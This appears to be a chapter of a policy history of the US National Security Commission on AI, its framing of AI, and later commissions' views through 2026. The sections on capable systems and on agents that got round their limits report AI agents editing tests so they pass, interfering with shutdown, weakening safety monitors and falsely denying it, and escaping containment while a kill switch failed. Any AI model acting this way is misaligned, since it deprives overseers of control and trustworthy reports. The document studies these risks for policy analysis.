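In this chapter, human control mostly means that a person has the authority to say yes or no. That authority is necessary, but it protects people only if the person deciding has sound information. An officer who approves a strike after reading an AI system's summary of the evidence has kept formal control, even if the summary left out the one report with evidence against the strike. If the system left it out by mistake, chapter 7's tests might catch the fault. They would be much less likely to catch it if the system had learned in training that officers give higher ratings to summaries that agree with them.

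### A capable system with the wrong goal

The difference between the two kinds of failure is easiest to see in programming. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair some software until it passes a set of automatic checks. A weak agent tries and fails, which is an ordinary failure. A stronger agent may edit the checks so that they always pass, which meets the measurable goal without repairing the software. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because training rewards whatever scores well. Greater ability alone does not solve the problem, since a more capable agent can find more shortcuts.

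Resistance to correction can arise in a similar way, even if nobody programs in a survival instinct. An agent cannot finish its work once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal.

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had studied the problem mathematically well before the commission started work. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a machine that has a plan and does not know how much its user would value it. Say there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the user and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. The machine has three options:

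- Carry out the plan: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose the plan and let the user stop it: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The last option is best because the user will stop the plan only when it is bad. A machine that aims at the user's good but is unsure what that is therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. But if the machine is certain that the plan is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and if users sometimes stop good plans by mistake, it loses. So a machine's willingness to accept correction depends on its goal and on how certain it is, and a count of false positives measures neither. The paper does not explain how to give a large neural network the right goal or the right amount of doubt, which was and still is the hard part.

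The commission came close to this subject in its detailed plan for chapter 11. Under testing, it asked for research on better methods to "explore, predict, and control" the behaviour of individual AI systems. An official could have read that request broadly enough to fund alignment research, but the commission's stated reasons were to prevent surprises when several systems work together and to understand how performance gets worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Its list of priorities also includes research to help systems accomplish goals independently, with little or no supervision, but has no matching entry on ensuring that those goals are the right ones.

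On page 36 of its final report, the commission acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals fit human values. The January draft's paragraph on general AI contains neither point. The call for alignment research was probably one of the first by an official American body, and the commission deserves credit for it. But none of the 11 research priorities in the plan for chapter 11 mentions alignment by name, and the plan doesn't specify an agency or a sum of money for it.

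### Early warnings

On 30 September 2020, the last day for public comments, the commission received a submission from three organisations that studied these risks: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank on the gravest threats to humanity; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with powerful technologies; and CHAI. Their 15-page *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) argues that competition with other great powers cannot be the only concern of American AI policy.

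Some of what they asked for resembles what the commission later recommended.

| Request in the joint comment | The commission's position |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, above all nuclear ones | Only people may authorise a nuclear launch |
| Talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Talks with Russia and China about escalation |
| An expert body that briefs the government twice a year on AI ethics | A standing body of experts that advises agencies as needed |
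| Tests for unlikely but catastrophic failures, with regular outside review | Continuous testing, "aggressive stress testing" and reviews of high-risk systems |
| Incentives in the Pentagon that put safety ahead of speed | An "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025, with advice to be quick without hurrying |
| Particular attention to general AI in intelligence forecasts | Research towards general AI, and the call for alignment research |

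The similarities don't prove that the comment had any influence. The commission had proposed an expert body in early 2020, for example, and the three groups endorsed the idea and asked for more frequent briefings. The sharpest disagreement was about speed. The commission had written in its interim report that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction". GCRI, FLI and CHAI replied that the Pentagon should speed up its reviews of autonomous systems only in specific and unusual circumstances, because early use on the battlefield makes failures more likely.

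In their comment, they also listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" as one possible cause of disaster in complex systems such as power grids and nuclear command networks. An objective function is the formula that a system's training tries to maximise. In their advice on forecasting, they wrote that general AI might arrive "in coming years or decades" and deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". They also noted that new methods could remove the need for labelled data. GPT-3 had gone a long way towards doing so four months earlier.

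Yet the comment would not have taught a busy staff member much about alignment. Most of it concerns pandemics, climate change, arms races and diplomacy. It gives misalignment one clause and general AI one sentence, with a footnote to a magazine article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. The three groups did not explain why a more capable system might be harder to correct, though CHAI had published on that question. They may have thought a commission on national security would listen more readily to arguments about accidents and escalation. Still, the commission can fairly say that the comment did not make the case for worrying about alignment. The January draft is harder to excuse, because it put general AI "decades away" without mentioning that specialists had described it as a serious risk.

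In April 2021, a month after the final report, the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed it for Vox. She thought the commission had grasped how large a change AI would bring, but she criticised it for presenting AI as a race and for neglecting alignment. The criticism about alignment is mostly fair, since little followed from the passage on page 36.

Piper's two criticisms are connected, because a race can make developers cut corners on safety. The joint comment cited *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which models this effect. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A disaster is more likely if the winner has taken fewer precautions. The danger grows when there are more teams and, surprisingly, when the teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that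 knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on precautions.

The model is very simple and leaves out the commission's main worry, that an authoritarian government might win. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be about as bad as an accident will accept more risk to prevent it. The commission did not discuss this trade-off openly. Its executive summary called for leadership to "win the AI era", and the chapters on safety mostly assume a race and discuss how to run it responsibly.

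The commission had kept the idea of a race separate from general AI, but the two later merged. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden administration became worried about general AI after ChatGPT came out. Many in Washington came to believe that general AI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. To people who believe this, delaying a few months for safety tests looks far riskier than it did in 2021.

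### Agents that got round their limits

Until about 2024, worries about AI systems that resist correction rested mostly on theory and small experiments, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from commercial models.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was going to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions, which is a more ordinary explanation than a drive to survive. Even if that is right, a shutdown command that fails 7% of the time is a poor safeguard.

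In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, reported on "covert actions", such as a model withholding information its user needs. Extra training cut the rate in o3 from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But after the training, the model wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and models behave better when they recognise a test. So some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

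The next year, incidents occurred outside experiments. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic thought the effects were minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

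OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of that month, according to Fortune. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence in trying to finish the task, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation.

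The commission had not prepared for this kind of incident. In chapter 7 it recommended monitoring, and in footnotes it warned that agencies must protect the monitors from foreign spies and outside tampering. It did not raise the possibility that the monitored system might interfere with the monitors. Unlike a foreign spy, that system has its users' permission to work on the same computers.

#### The pause in September 2026

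In the most serious of these incidents, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

This was OpenAI's second pause in training. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company had already improved its test security after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but that the improvements had not been enough.

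The monitoring system worked, but the containment barrier and the automatic shutdown both failed. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The shutdown should then have ended the run, but the model kept going for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this the failure of a "kill switch". Little harm seems to have followed, partly because of what the model happened to do with its access.

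OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. It announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the new system works as designed, it is about 250 times faster than the stop in September. The company also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release.

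### What testing and monitoring can settle

A defender of the commission could point out that chapter 7 includes monitoring while a system runs, limits on the damage when a part fails, and reviews of high-risk systems. A safety case is close to a written form of what the commission called justified confidence. If frontier companies had fully met the commission's standards, someone might have found the faulty shutdown in a stress test rather than during an escape.

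Another argument in the commission's defence is that operators can contain a system without knowing its goals. A bank does not need to know its cashiers' intentions, because it counts the money each evening and requires two signatures for large payments. Similarly, a company can treat its model as possibly untrustworthy, restrict what it can reach, record what it does and keep a reliable means of stopping it. On this view, the commission was right to concentrate on safeguards that engineers can build, especially since nobody in 2021 knew how to check a neural network's goals.

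Relying on safeguards works as long as they are stronger than the system. In the incidents of 2026, a system got past some of them, and companies expect to have more capable systems soon. A system that became much more capable every few months would eventually find a way around its safeguards, and its developers would then need to know whether the system itself was honest.

Tests of behaviour have trouble answering that question, and simple statistics show why. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some value, a tester needs that chance to be under 5%, which takes about 3/*p* clean trials:

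- for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 trials;
- for a failure rate below 1 in a million, about 3 million trials.

The second line is the problem of rare catastrophes, which GCRI, FLI and CHAI raised in 2020. A company could run 3 million automated trials, since computers are cheap. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. Fog breaks the first assumption for a system that finds ships, and the commission's advice to retest in new settings addresses this. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them breaks the second. More trials would not help, because they would only show how the model behaves when it has signs of being in a test.

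OpenAI faced a smaller version of the same difficulty with its agents. It had full records of what they did but could not tell whether they were clumsily trying too hard to finish their tasks or doing something worse. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem but would do little about a system that was hiding its actions for other reasons.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

One response is to let outsiders examine more than a finished model's answers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two groups that study the insides of neural networks, the nonprofit Transluce and the company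 Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The commission's scheme had no place for embedded evaluators. Its accountable officials would have worked in government agencies and checked the systems those agencies used, but the most worrying behaviour of 2026 appeared inside private companies, often before a model had any customers. Embedded evaluators can see a model at that stage and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary internal work, a comparison that outside testing misses. However, they need the companies' permission, and six people are not many for a company that trains models continuously.

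Loss of control has meanwhile become an ordinary subject for security specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. Speakers warned that systems built to reach goals in competitive settings might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped them keep operating. They also thought failures might be long patterns of behaviour that are hard to notice or interrupt, rather than single errors. This is rather different from treating failures as false positives and false negatives.

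The policy options from the meeting include war games about loss-of-control incidents, a system for companies to report such incidents to the government, and warning signs based on abilities, such as whether a model can automate research. None of these requires a confident prediction of when general AI will arrive, and the commission could have recommended all of them in 2021. The meeting was not a neutral sample of opinion, since the FLI, which co-wrote the 2020 comment with two others, helped organise it and paid for it. The Federation of American Scientists also found that the government still lacked robust contingency plans for systems of this kind.

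#### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside tests, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would help write rules that protected them from competitors.

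In 2020 the three groups worried about generals who put speed ahead of safety. By 2026 the people asking for more time included the staff and leaders of the companies in the race. Their request makes sense by the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, since no team can slow down much without risking defeat unless the others slow down too. Sacks's objection also has some force, because the companies that would have to wait are already ahead, and a shared pause would hurt them less than it would hurt a rival trying to catch up.

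During a wait of 60 to 90 days, evaluators could search for weak barriers and test the emergency stops, and the failures of September 2026 suggest that this would be worth doing. Determining a new model's goals would be much harder, because the research the commission endorsed on page 36 has not yet produced a reliable way to do it.

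## What commissioners and later commissions said, 2021 to 2026

Several commissioners kept working on AI policy after the commission dissolved in October 2021, and their later work gives some idea of what they thought had changed. It is imperfect evidence, because they were trying to influence new policy and had little reason to revisit old mistakes. But within two years, the chair and the executive director had gone from giving language models little attention to making them central to their argument.

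### Before ChatGPT

In the month the commission closed, Schmidt and Bajraktari founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded think tank that hired some of the commission's staff. A critic of both bodies noted in AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) that SCSP had the same leaders and stated goals as the commission. Work joined SCSP's board, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission.

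SCSP published its first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In the preface, Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that the commission had left "much unfinished business". They meant the other technologies in the contest with China, not language models, and they wanted to give chips, 5G networks, biotechnology, energy and manufacturing the same attention as AI. They also thought that the current wave of digital technology was "now cresting" and that the next one would come in the physical and biological world.

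SCSP had noticed that large models "continue to defy expectations", and it gave them a short "ghost chapter". Its staff put some of the report's questions to GPT-3, a model from Anthropic, and BLOOM, which was available from Hugging Face, and printed the best of several answers to each. Because its training text ended in 2021, Anthropic's model answered that Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine in 2022. SCSP pointed out that many human analysts had made the same mistake. The version of BLOOM it used had about 2.5 billion parameters, a seventieth of GPT-3's size, so the exercise showed little about the effect of scale.

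SCSP expected the models to improve at an accelerating rate, which was a better forecast than the commission's, but it did not connect this improvement with computing power. Its section on compute covers edge computing, quantum computers, chips modelled on the brain, and images and videos stored in bacterial DNA. The section does not discuss the size or cost of training runs, although Hoffmann and colleagues had published their revised scaling laws six months earlier.

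### The 2023 report on generative AI

In the spring of 2023 SCSP set up a task force on generative AI, chaired by Andrew Moore, the commissioner who had run Google Cloud's AI division, and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The task force met three times, and SCSP used many of its findings in *Generative AI* (2023), published that September. The staff used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to help summarise research and look for counterarguments.

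In the preface, Schmidt and Bajraktari called large language models a "step change" and a "fundamentally different and promising path" for AI. SCSP now thought extremely powerful capabilities could arrive within five years. It cited the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the claim that computing power was the main limit on building better models. That paper had been public for 14 months when the commission delivered its final report, so SCSP was attaching new importance to evidence that had been available to the commission.

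Yet the executive summary treats generative AI as "one of the many applications of AI", with the same basic requirements as the rest: data, compute, people and a healthy innovation system. This is hard to reconcile with a fundamentally different path, but it let SCSP keep most of the commission's programme, including its belief that people matter most, and add to it. The main additions come from the 2023 report and from two summaries of its advice on regulation, SCSP's *Memo to the President and Congress on Governance of Generative AI* and *Governance of Generative AI* (both 2023).

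| Subject | The commission, 2021 | SCSP, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Standards, tests and responsible officials for the systems that agencies use | Regulators adapt their existing powers, sector by sector; Congress turns principles for responsible AI into law |
| Fake media | An operations centre; research on detection and on proving origin | An industry standard of conduct; an agency that alerts the public to fakes |
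| Military use | Software teams that find, adapt and install applications | One interface that splits a request into tasks and calls up the right tools; models trained on military language; a unit for experiments |
| Arms race | Talks with Russia and China about escalation | Shared international rules, with enforceable consequences for AI weapons |

The first row shows the largest change. In April 2023 AI Now was still criticising SCSP for favouring "non-regulatory approaches to governance", but five months later SCSP asked Congress to legislate. The military proposals show that SCSP understood the use of a general-purpose model, since an interface that can break down any request doesn't need a separate program for each job. The Pentagon's main portal later offered general models made by companies, which put part of that idea into practice.

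SCSP also discussed models with published parameters, which the commission had barely needed to consider. It noted that Falcon-40B, from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, performed at the highest level with 75% of the compute GPT-3 had needed. It thought users could remove the safeguards from nearly any published model. Because it considered the spread of such models "irreversible", it wanted the government to build resilience and stop pursuing unattainable controls.

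Less changed on alignment. SCSP listed misalignment as one of three kinds of threat, which the commission had not done in its chapter on threats. But SCSP defined the term as a gap between what a user intends and what the model produces, and its examples were biased content, factual errors and missed context. These are all reliability failures, so this treatment is close to the commission's approach in chapter 7. An agent that edits the tests it is supposed to pass would fit the definition only loosely.

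#### What "more general AI" had meant

In a footnote in the 2023 report, SCSP recalled that after "much debate" the commissioners had chosen the phrase "more general artificial intelligence" to describe a stage between narrow AI and AGI.

This shows that the commissioners had discussed the subject more than their single paragraph on it suggests. But it also makes their treatment of GPT-3 look worse, since they had a name for the middle stage and did not apply it to the model in their own footnotes. The footnote recalling this was written two years later, by people with an interest in showing that the old report had allowed for ChatGPT.

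Former commission staff returned to the phrase in November 2024. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, set out four stages: the AI of the day, a "more-general" stage, AGI and superintelligence. They described three developments that would lead there:

- Language models get better as companies make them larger, unless the cost, the energy needed or a shortage of data stops this.
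- Researchers improve and combine particular abilities, such as reasoning, planning, memory, and the use of sound and images.
- The inputs improve, including chips, data, networks and energy.

The first of these is the scaling hypothesis, which the commission had left out of its forecast. The second closely resembles the commission's list of research frontiers and shares several items with it, such as learning from less data. So the staff had added scaling to their earlier view and kept the rest. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, gave this view some support because it combined a large language model with a new way of training it to reason.

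Maykish and colleagues also came close to admitting that one of the commission's assumptions no longer held. They wrote that labelling data had been a barrier for machine learning in 2021, and that AI systems could now do the labelling themselves. This is true of many specialised systems, but GPT-3 had already avoided most of the barrier in 2020 by learning from unlabelled text.

### Schmidt, Horvitz and Matheny

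Schmidt was impressed by GPT-3 earlier than the final report suggests. In November 2021, a month after the commission dissolved, he published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They open the book with three examples, one of which is GPT-3. They must have written much of it while the commission was still at work, so Schmidt's own view as chair cannot explain why the final report mentions GPT-3 only in footnotes.

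The same three published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in the Wall Street Journal in February 2023. They compared ChatGPT's effect on human thought to that of the printing press, and worried that people would come to rely on its answers without knowing how it had reached them. Schmidt went further in *Genesis*, which he wrote with Kissinger and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they asked readers to think about a time when humans would not be "the only or even the principal actors on our planet". The 2021 report that Schmidt endorsed had treated AI mostly as a tool that governments were too slow to adopt.

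Horvitz's change of emphasis came through his research. In March 2023 he and other Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They thought the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI, though they found that it planned badly and might need something beyond next-word prediction. Twenty-six months earlier, the commission's draft had put breakthroughs towards general AI "decades away". Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so the AGI label calls for some caution. SCSP nevertheless cited the paper to support its own warning that AGI was coming into view, so part of the case for the new position came from a former commissioner.

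Matheny, one of the commissioners, became head of the research organisation RAND in 2022. In April 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the country needed a licensing system for the most powerful models, with limits that took account of the computing used to build them. The commission had wanted the government to provide more computing to researchers, while Matheny wanted it to use computing to decide whom to regulate. President Biden's reporting rule, six months later, was a milder version of Matheny's idea.

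Work's views are harder to separate from those of SCSP, which thanked him as a board member in its 2022 and 2023 reports. None of these later works includes a plain statement that the commission had underestimated language models. The commissioners changed their advice and mostly presented the changes as a response to new events.

### Whether to race for general AI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor relations between the two countries, went much further than the NSCAI had. In November 2024 its top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought. The Washington Times reported that the commission wanted Congress to give the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data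 centre companies, and wanted the secretary of defense to make the work a national priority.

One of its members, Michael Kuiken, said being the first mover was "critical" because the United States would otherwise be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". The NSCAI had also believed in first-mover advantages, but mainly for whoever put AI to use first. Kuiken's argument assumes that a single invention would give its owner a lasting lead. If AI improves gradually and rivals are only months behind, being first to AGI would be worth much less than he thought.

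The companies would still have built the models under this plan. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) says a president might go further and use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to accept defence contracts, to put AGI development under direct government control.

Schmidt opposed the idea four months later in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that if the United States tried to build a lead it could use as a weapon, China would try to sabotage the project by cyber attack or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. It called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

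To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 40% chance of giving the rival a decisive lead, and rates that outcome as a loss of 100. Sabotage works with probability *q* and brings retaliation, which the government rates as a loss of 15.

- Do nothing: an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40
- Sabotage: an expected loss of 15 + (1 − *q*) × 40

Sabotage is the better choice when *q* is above 15/40, or 37.5%. The standoff therefore depends on data centres being easy to disrupt. A government that hides its computing, spreads it over many sites or protects it well can push *q* below 37.5%, leaving its rival with no good way to stop it.

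A government also has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack, and there is no obvious moment to do so when research accelerates steadily, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic in 2026. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were probably right that a public race for superintelligence would provoke China, but their remedy requires very good intelligence about private laboratories.

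The other two parts of their strategy are closer to the commission's work. One was to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue groups by tracking advanced chips and guarding the parameters of the best models. The other was to keep the country competitive, partly by making more chips at home. The first is in tension with SCSP's view in 2023 that governments could not stop the spread of published models. Schmidt had apparently come to think it was worth slowing the spread of the most dangerous models.

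In an August 2025 New York Times essay, Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu argued that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was a distraction from putting existing AI to use, which China was doing faster. The commission had made nearly the same argument in 2021, but Schmidt and Xu could assume that capable general models were already for sale.

### The Atlantic Council's commission

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran a commission on AI from October 2025 to June 2026. It had no mandate from Congress, though two senators and two representatives, from both parties, were its honorary co-chairs. Its members included people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, while the NSCAI had no member from a company whose main business was large language models. The think tank counted about 18 new frontier models during the commission's eight months, roughly one every two weeks.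 In its two years of work, the NSCAI had only one such model to consider, GPT-3.

Like Schmidt and Xu, the commission wanted more attention to adoption. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) made innovation and the use of AI across society "equal priorities" and warned against concentrating on the race to AGI. It also rejected a "narrow Manhattan Project", because AI depends on chips, power, networks, skills and data all at once. This is recognisably the NSCAI's stack, but with energy as a separate subject. The new commission also shared the NSCAI's interest in government data, and pointed to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to build a platform for using federal scientific data with AI.

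Competition with China survived in every one of these reports, but the evidence about it changed.

| Year | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The NSCAI: China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade |
| 2022 | SCSP: the United States has a small lead, and China is catching up quickly |
| 2023 | SCSP: China's public language models are at least a few months behind |
| 2026 | Atlantic Council: American companies have the best models, but the gap is narrowing |

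The Atlantic Council also reported that Chinese open models went from 1.2% to 30% of use during 2025. Those figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, so they leave out most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, but they still show real demand. The NSCAI had feared that Chinese companies would win foreign markets and collect their users' data. However, someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers sends nothing back to its maker. The spread of Chinese models could therefore give Beijing influence over standards and suppliers without the large amounts of personal data that the NSCAI expected.

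Public opinion had become a much larger concern. According to Stanford figures cited by the Atlantic Council, 38% of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79% to 84% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. A poll by Gallup and SCSP found that 60% of Americans distrusted AI at least somewhat. The NSCAI had warned that the public would not support systems that failed often. By 2026 people also worried about jobs, children and electricity bills, and systems that work perfectly may increase the worry about jobs.

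The Atlantic Council's commission called its recommendations "directional rather than prescriptive", so it gave Congress less ready-made legislation than the NSCAI had. But it proposed a national scorecard of measurable indicators, which would have helped with the 2025 deadline for an "AI-ready" Pentagon. It also proposed a federal framework that sorts AI uses by risk and requires incident reports. None of its seven main findings is about loss of control.

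Its strongest language was about cyber attacks, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It argued that staying ahead of China would buy time for the government, companies and allies to strengthen their defences. The British tests suggest this may not be much time, because published models are only months behind the best ones on cyber tasks.

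## Why the commission framed AI as it did

The commissioners changed their advice in later work but did not explain why the final report had mentioned GPT-3 only in footnotes. Any explanation has to come from documents written while the commission was still at work: the law, an interim report, testimony to Congress, outside comments and some internal records.

Several causes are plausible, and each would have left different evidence. If the commissioners ran short of time after GPT-3 appeared, the passages they wrote last should be the most up to date. If they lacked a source who understood scaling, no such source should appear in their records. If business interests shaped the report, its omissions should favor those businesses.

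### The mandate

Congress told the commission to advance AI for security and defence, so it would naturally write more about budgets, recruitment and weapons than about whether the technology might become hard to control. The mandate also explains much of the competitive tone. The slides on the law in NSCAI's *Organizational Documents* (2020) begin with American competitiveness, technological advantage and foreign investment, so Congress had described AI as a contest between countries before anyone joined the commission.

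The mandate explains less about why the commission emphasized adoption. Congress wrote of advancing the "development" of AI, and the commissioners turned this into a question about using it. In September 2019 one of their working groups met for a day under the title "Maintaining Global Leadership in National Security AI Application". According to NSCAI's *Working Group Summaries of Conclusions* (2020), its objective was to find concrete steps to keep the United States ahead in applying AI. A group that took "development" literally would have had to ask which kinds of AI to develop, and language models would have been one possible answer.

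The commission did not feel confined by its legal mandate either. EPIC, a campaign group that had sued it, complained in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020) that the commission had strayed into state and local policing, trade policy and criticism of the European Union's data protection law. Congress had explicitly asked about the evolution of AI, so a chapter on language models would have fit the mandate better than any of these topics.

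### Judgments from before GPT-3

The commission set out its view of AI in its *Interim Report* (2019), six months before GPT-3 appeared. Under the heading "The Foreseeable Future", it noted that people disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. It then made the choice, reasonable at the time, to deal with narrow systems "rather than focusing on AGI in the near term".

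A technical appendix gave the reasons. The commission wrote there that what deep learning picks up is "typically shallow" and depends heavily on the training data. It reported a "growing consensus" that statistical methods faced significant limits and that the field would need fundamentally new approaches. To reduce the need for labelled data, it described four methods:

- weak supervision, in which software produces rough labels from rules or existing databases;
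- reinforcement learning, which can take place in simulations or games;
- few-shot learning, in which a system uses what it already knows to learn from a few examples;
- generative adversarial networks, the method behind many deepfakes.

The appendix leaves out training on ordinary text, the method behind GPT-3, although it was already in commercial use. Google announced in October 2019 that it was using BERT, a model trained this way, to interpret searches. The commission also knew about few-shot learning, but its example was object recognition. It cited OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for the quality of GPT-3's prose rather than for few-shot learning.

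Much of the 2019 account survived into 2021.

| Subject | Interim report, November 2019 | Draft and final report, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI needs | Talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration | The same six elements, in nearly the same words |
| Limits of machine learning | Biased, hard to interpret, dependent on labelled data and familiar conditions | Much the same list, in a footnote |
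| Direction of research | Towards systems that understand context and causes | Hybrid methods, common sense and better reasoning |
| General AI | Set aside in favour of narrow systems | Worth working towards, but "decades away" in the draft |
| Language software | Could help propagandists tailor their messages | Writes almost like a person |

The framing dates from before GPT-3, but a shortage of time does not explain why it lasted. In September 2020, four months after GPT-3 came out, Schmidt and colleagues testified to a House subcommittee. They repeated the seven principles of 2019 and never mentioned language models. They said AI was "no longer a long-term basic research challenge", because computing power, data and algorithms now made it possible to turn old theories into applications. But GPT-3 showed that the research was still producing surprises.

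The commission did take up other new subjects in 2020. It wrote a series of papers on the pandemic and designed a new academy for government technologists. For its September testimony, it compared five official lists of critical technologies and found that AI and eight other technologies, including biotechnology and hypersonic weapons, appeared on most of them. These additions did not require the commission to change anything it had already written, whereas taking GPT-3 seriously would have meant reconsidering the description of AI on which it had already based more than 80 recommendations.

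The interim report was more accurate than its successors on two points. In 2019 the commission wrote that China's larger pools of data might matter less than people thought, because data would bring diminishing returns as algorithms improved. The 2021 draft gave more weight to the feedback loop in which users bring data and data bring users. The interim report also named "lone wolves" among the people whom AI might help do harm, whereas the draft's chapter on threats was mostly about governments. Because the commission had considered lone attackers early on, the date of its judgments cannot explain why it later paid them less attention.

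### The members and what they knew

The commission's forecast resembles its technical members' research. According to the biographies in the NSCAI papers, Horvitz worked on collaboration between people and AI, and Ford ran an institute that builds technology to extend human thinking. The commission expected teaming between people and machines to be at the forefront of research. Chien specialised in automated planning for spacecraft, and planning is one of the six areas in the draft's table of current uses. Moore specialised in finding patterns in very large data sets, and the commission adopted his "stack" as its description of AI. None of these biographies mentions training large neural networks on text.

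The resemblance does not prove that the members favoured their own fields, which were all respectable answers to where AI was heading. But people who have spent decades on planning or teaming are unlikely to suggest that a larger text predictor might take over part of their subject. A member from OpenAI or DeepMind probably would have raised the possibility. Because the commissioners worked by consensus, one member who refused to accept "decades away" could have forced a discussion of the phrase.

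The commission had access to people who understood scaling. The interim report lists OpenAI among the organisations that the staff consulted between March and October 2019. The list is incomplete, and it includes Google but not DeepMind, which Google owned. Horvitz, one of the commissioners, was chief scientific officer of Microsoft, the company that had bet most heavily on scaling. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and took an exclusive licence to the model in September 2020. The public record does not show what Horvitz told the other commissioners about any of this.

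The consultation list suggests that the commission's choice of sources also shaped its framing. Well over a third of the roughly 170 entries are parts of the federal government, most of them military or intelligence bodies. The commission did consult OpenAI, but before GPT-3 existed.

### Briefings, experts and the public

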